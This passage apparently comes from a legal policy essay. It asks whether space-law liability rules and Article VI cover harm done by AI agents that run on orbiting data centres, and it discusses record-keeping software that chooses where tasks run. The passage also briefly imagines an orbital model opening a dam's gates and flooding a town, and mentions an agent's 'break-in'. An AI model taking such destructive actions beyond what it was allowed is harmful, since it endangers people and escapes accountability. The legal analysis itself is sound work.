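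The liability rules would help only a little. Lupi and de Sá e Frade note that these rules were meant for physical damage, while a data centre is more likely to cause lost data or an interrupted service. If a model in orbit opened the gates of a dam and flooded a town, the damage would be physical, but the victims' government would still face doubt about whether the rules cover damage a satellite causes without hitting anything. The same doubt arose over Starlink.

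Even on the traditional reading, the result would be arbitrary. The United States might answer for an agent running on a satellite but not for an identical agent in Texas. Operators may also move work between computers mid-task. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026), a technical paper on these networks, notes that existing regulations were written for fixed servers on the ground. It proposes software that considers legal restrictions when choosing where to run a task and keeps tamper-evident records. A developer could use such software to keep its riskiest agents on the ground, outside Article VI. After a break-in, the injured state would need the records to find out whether the agent had been in orbit at the time, but the developer would probably hold them.
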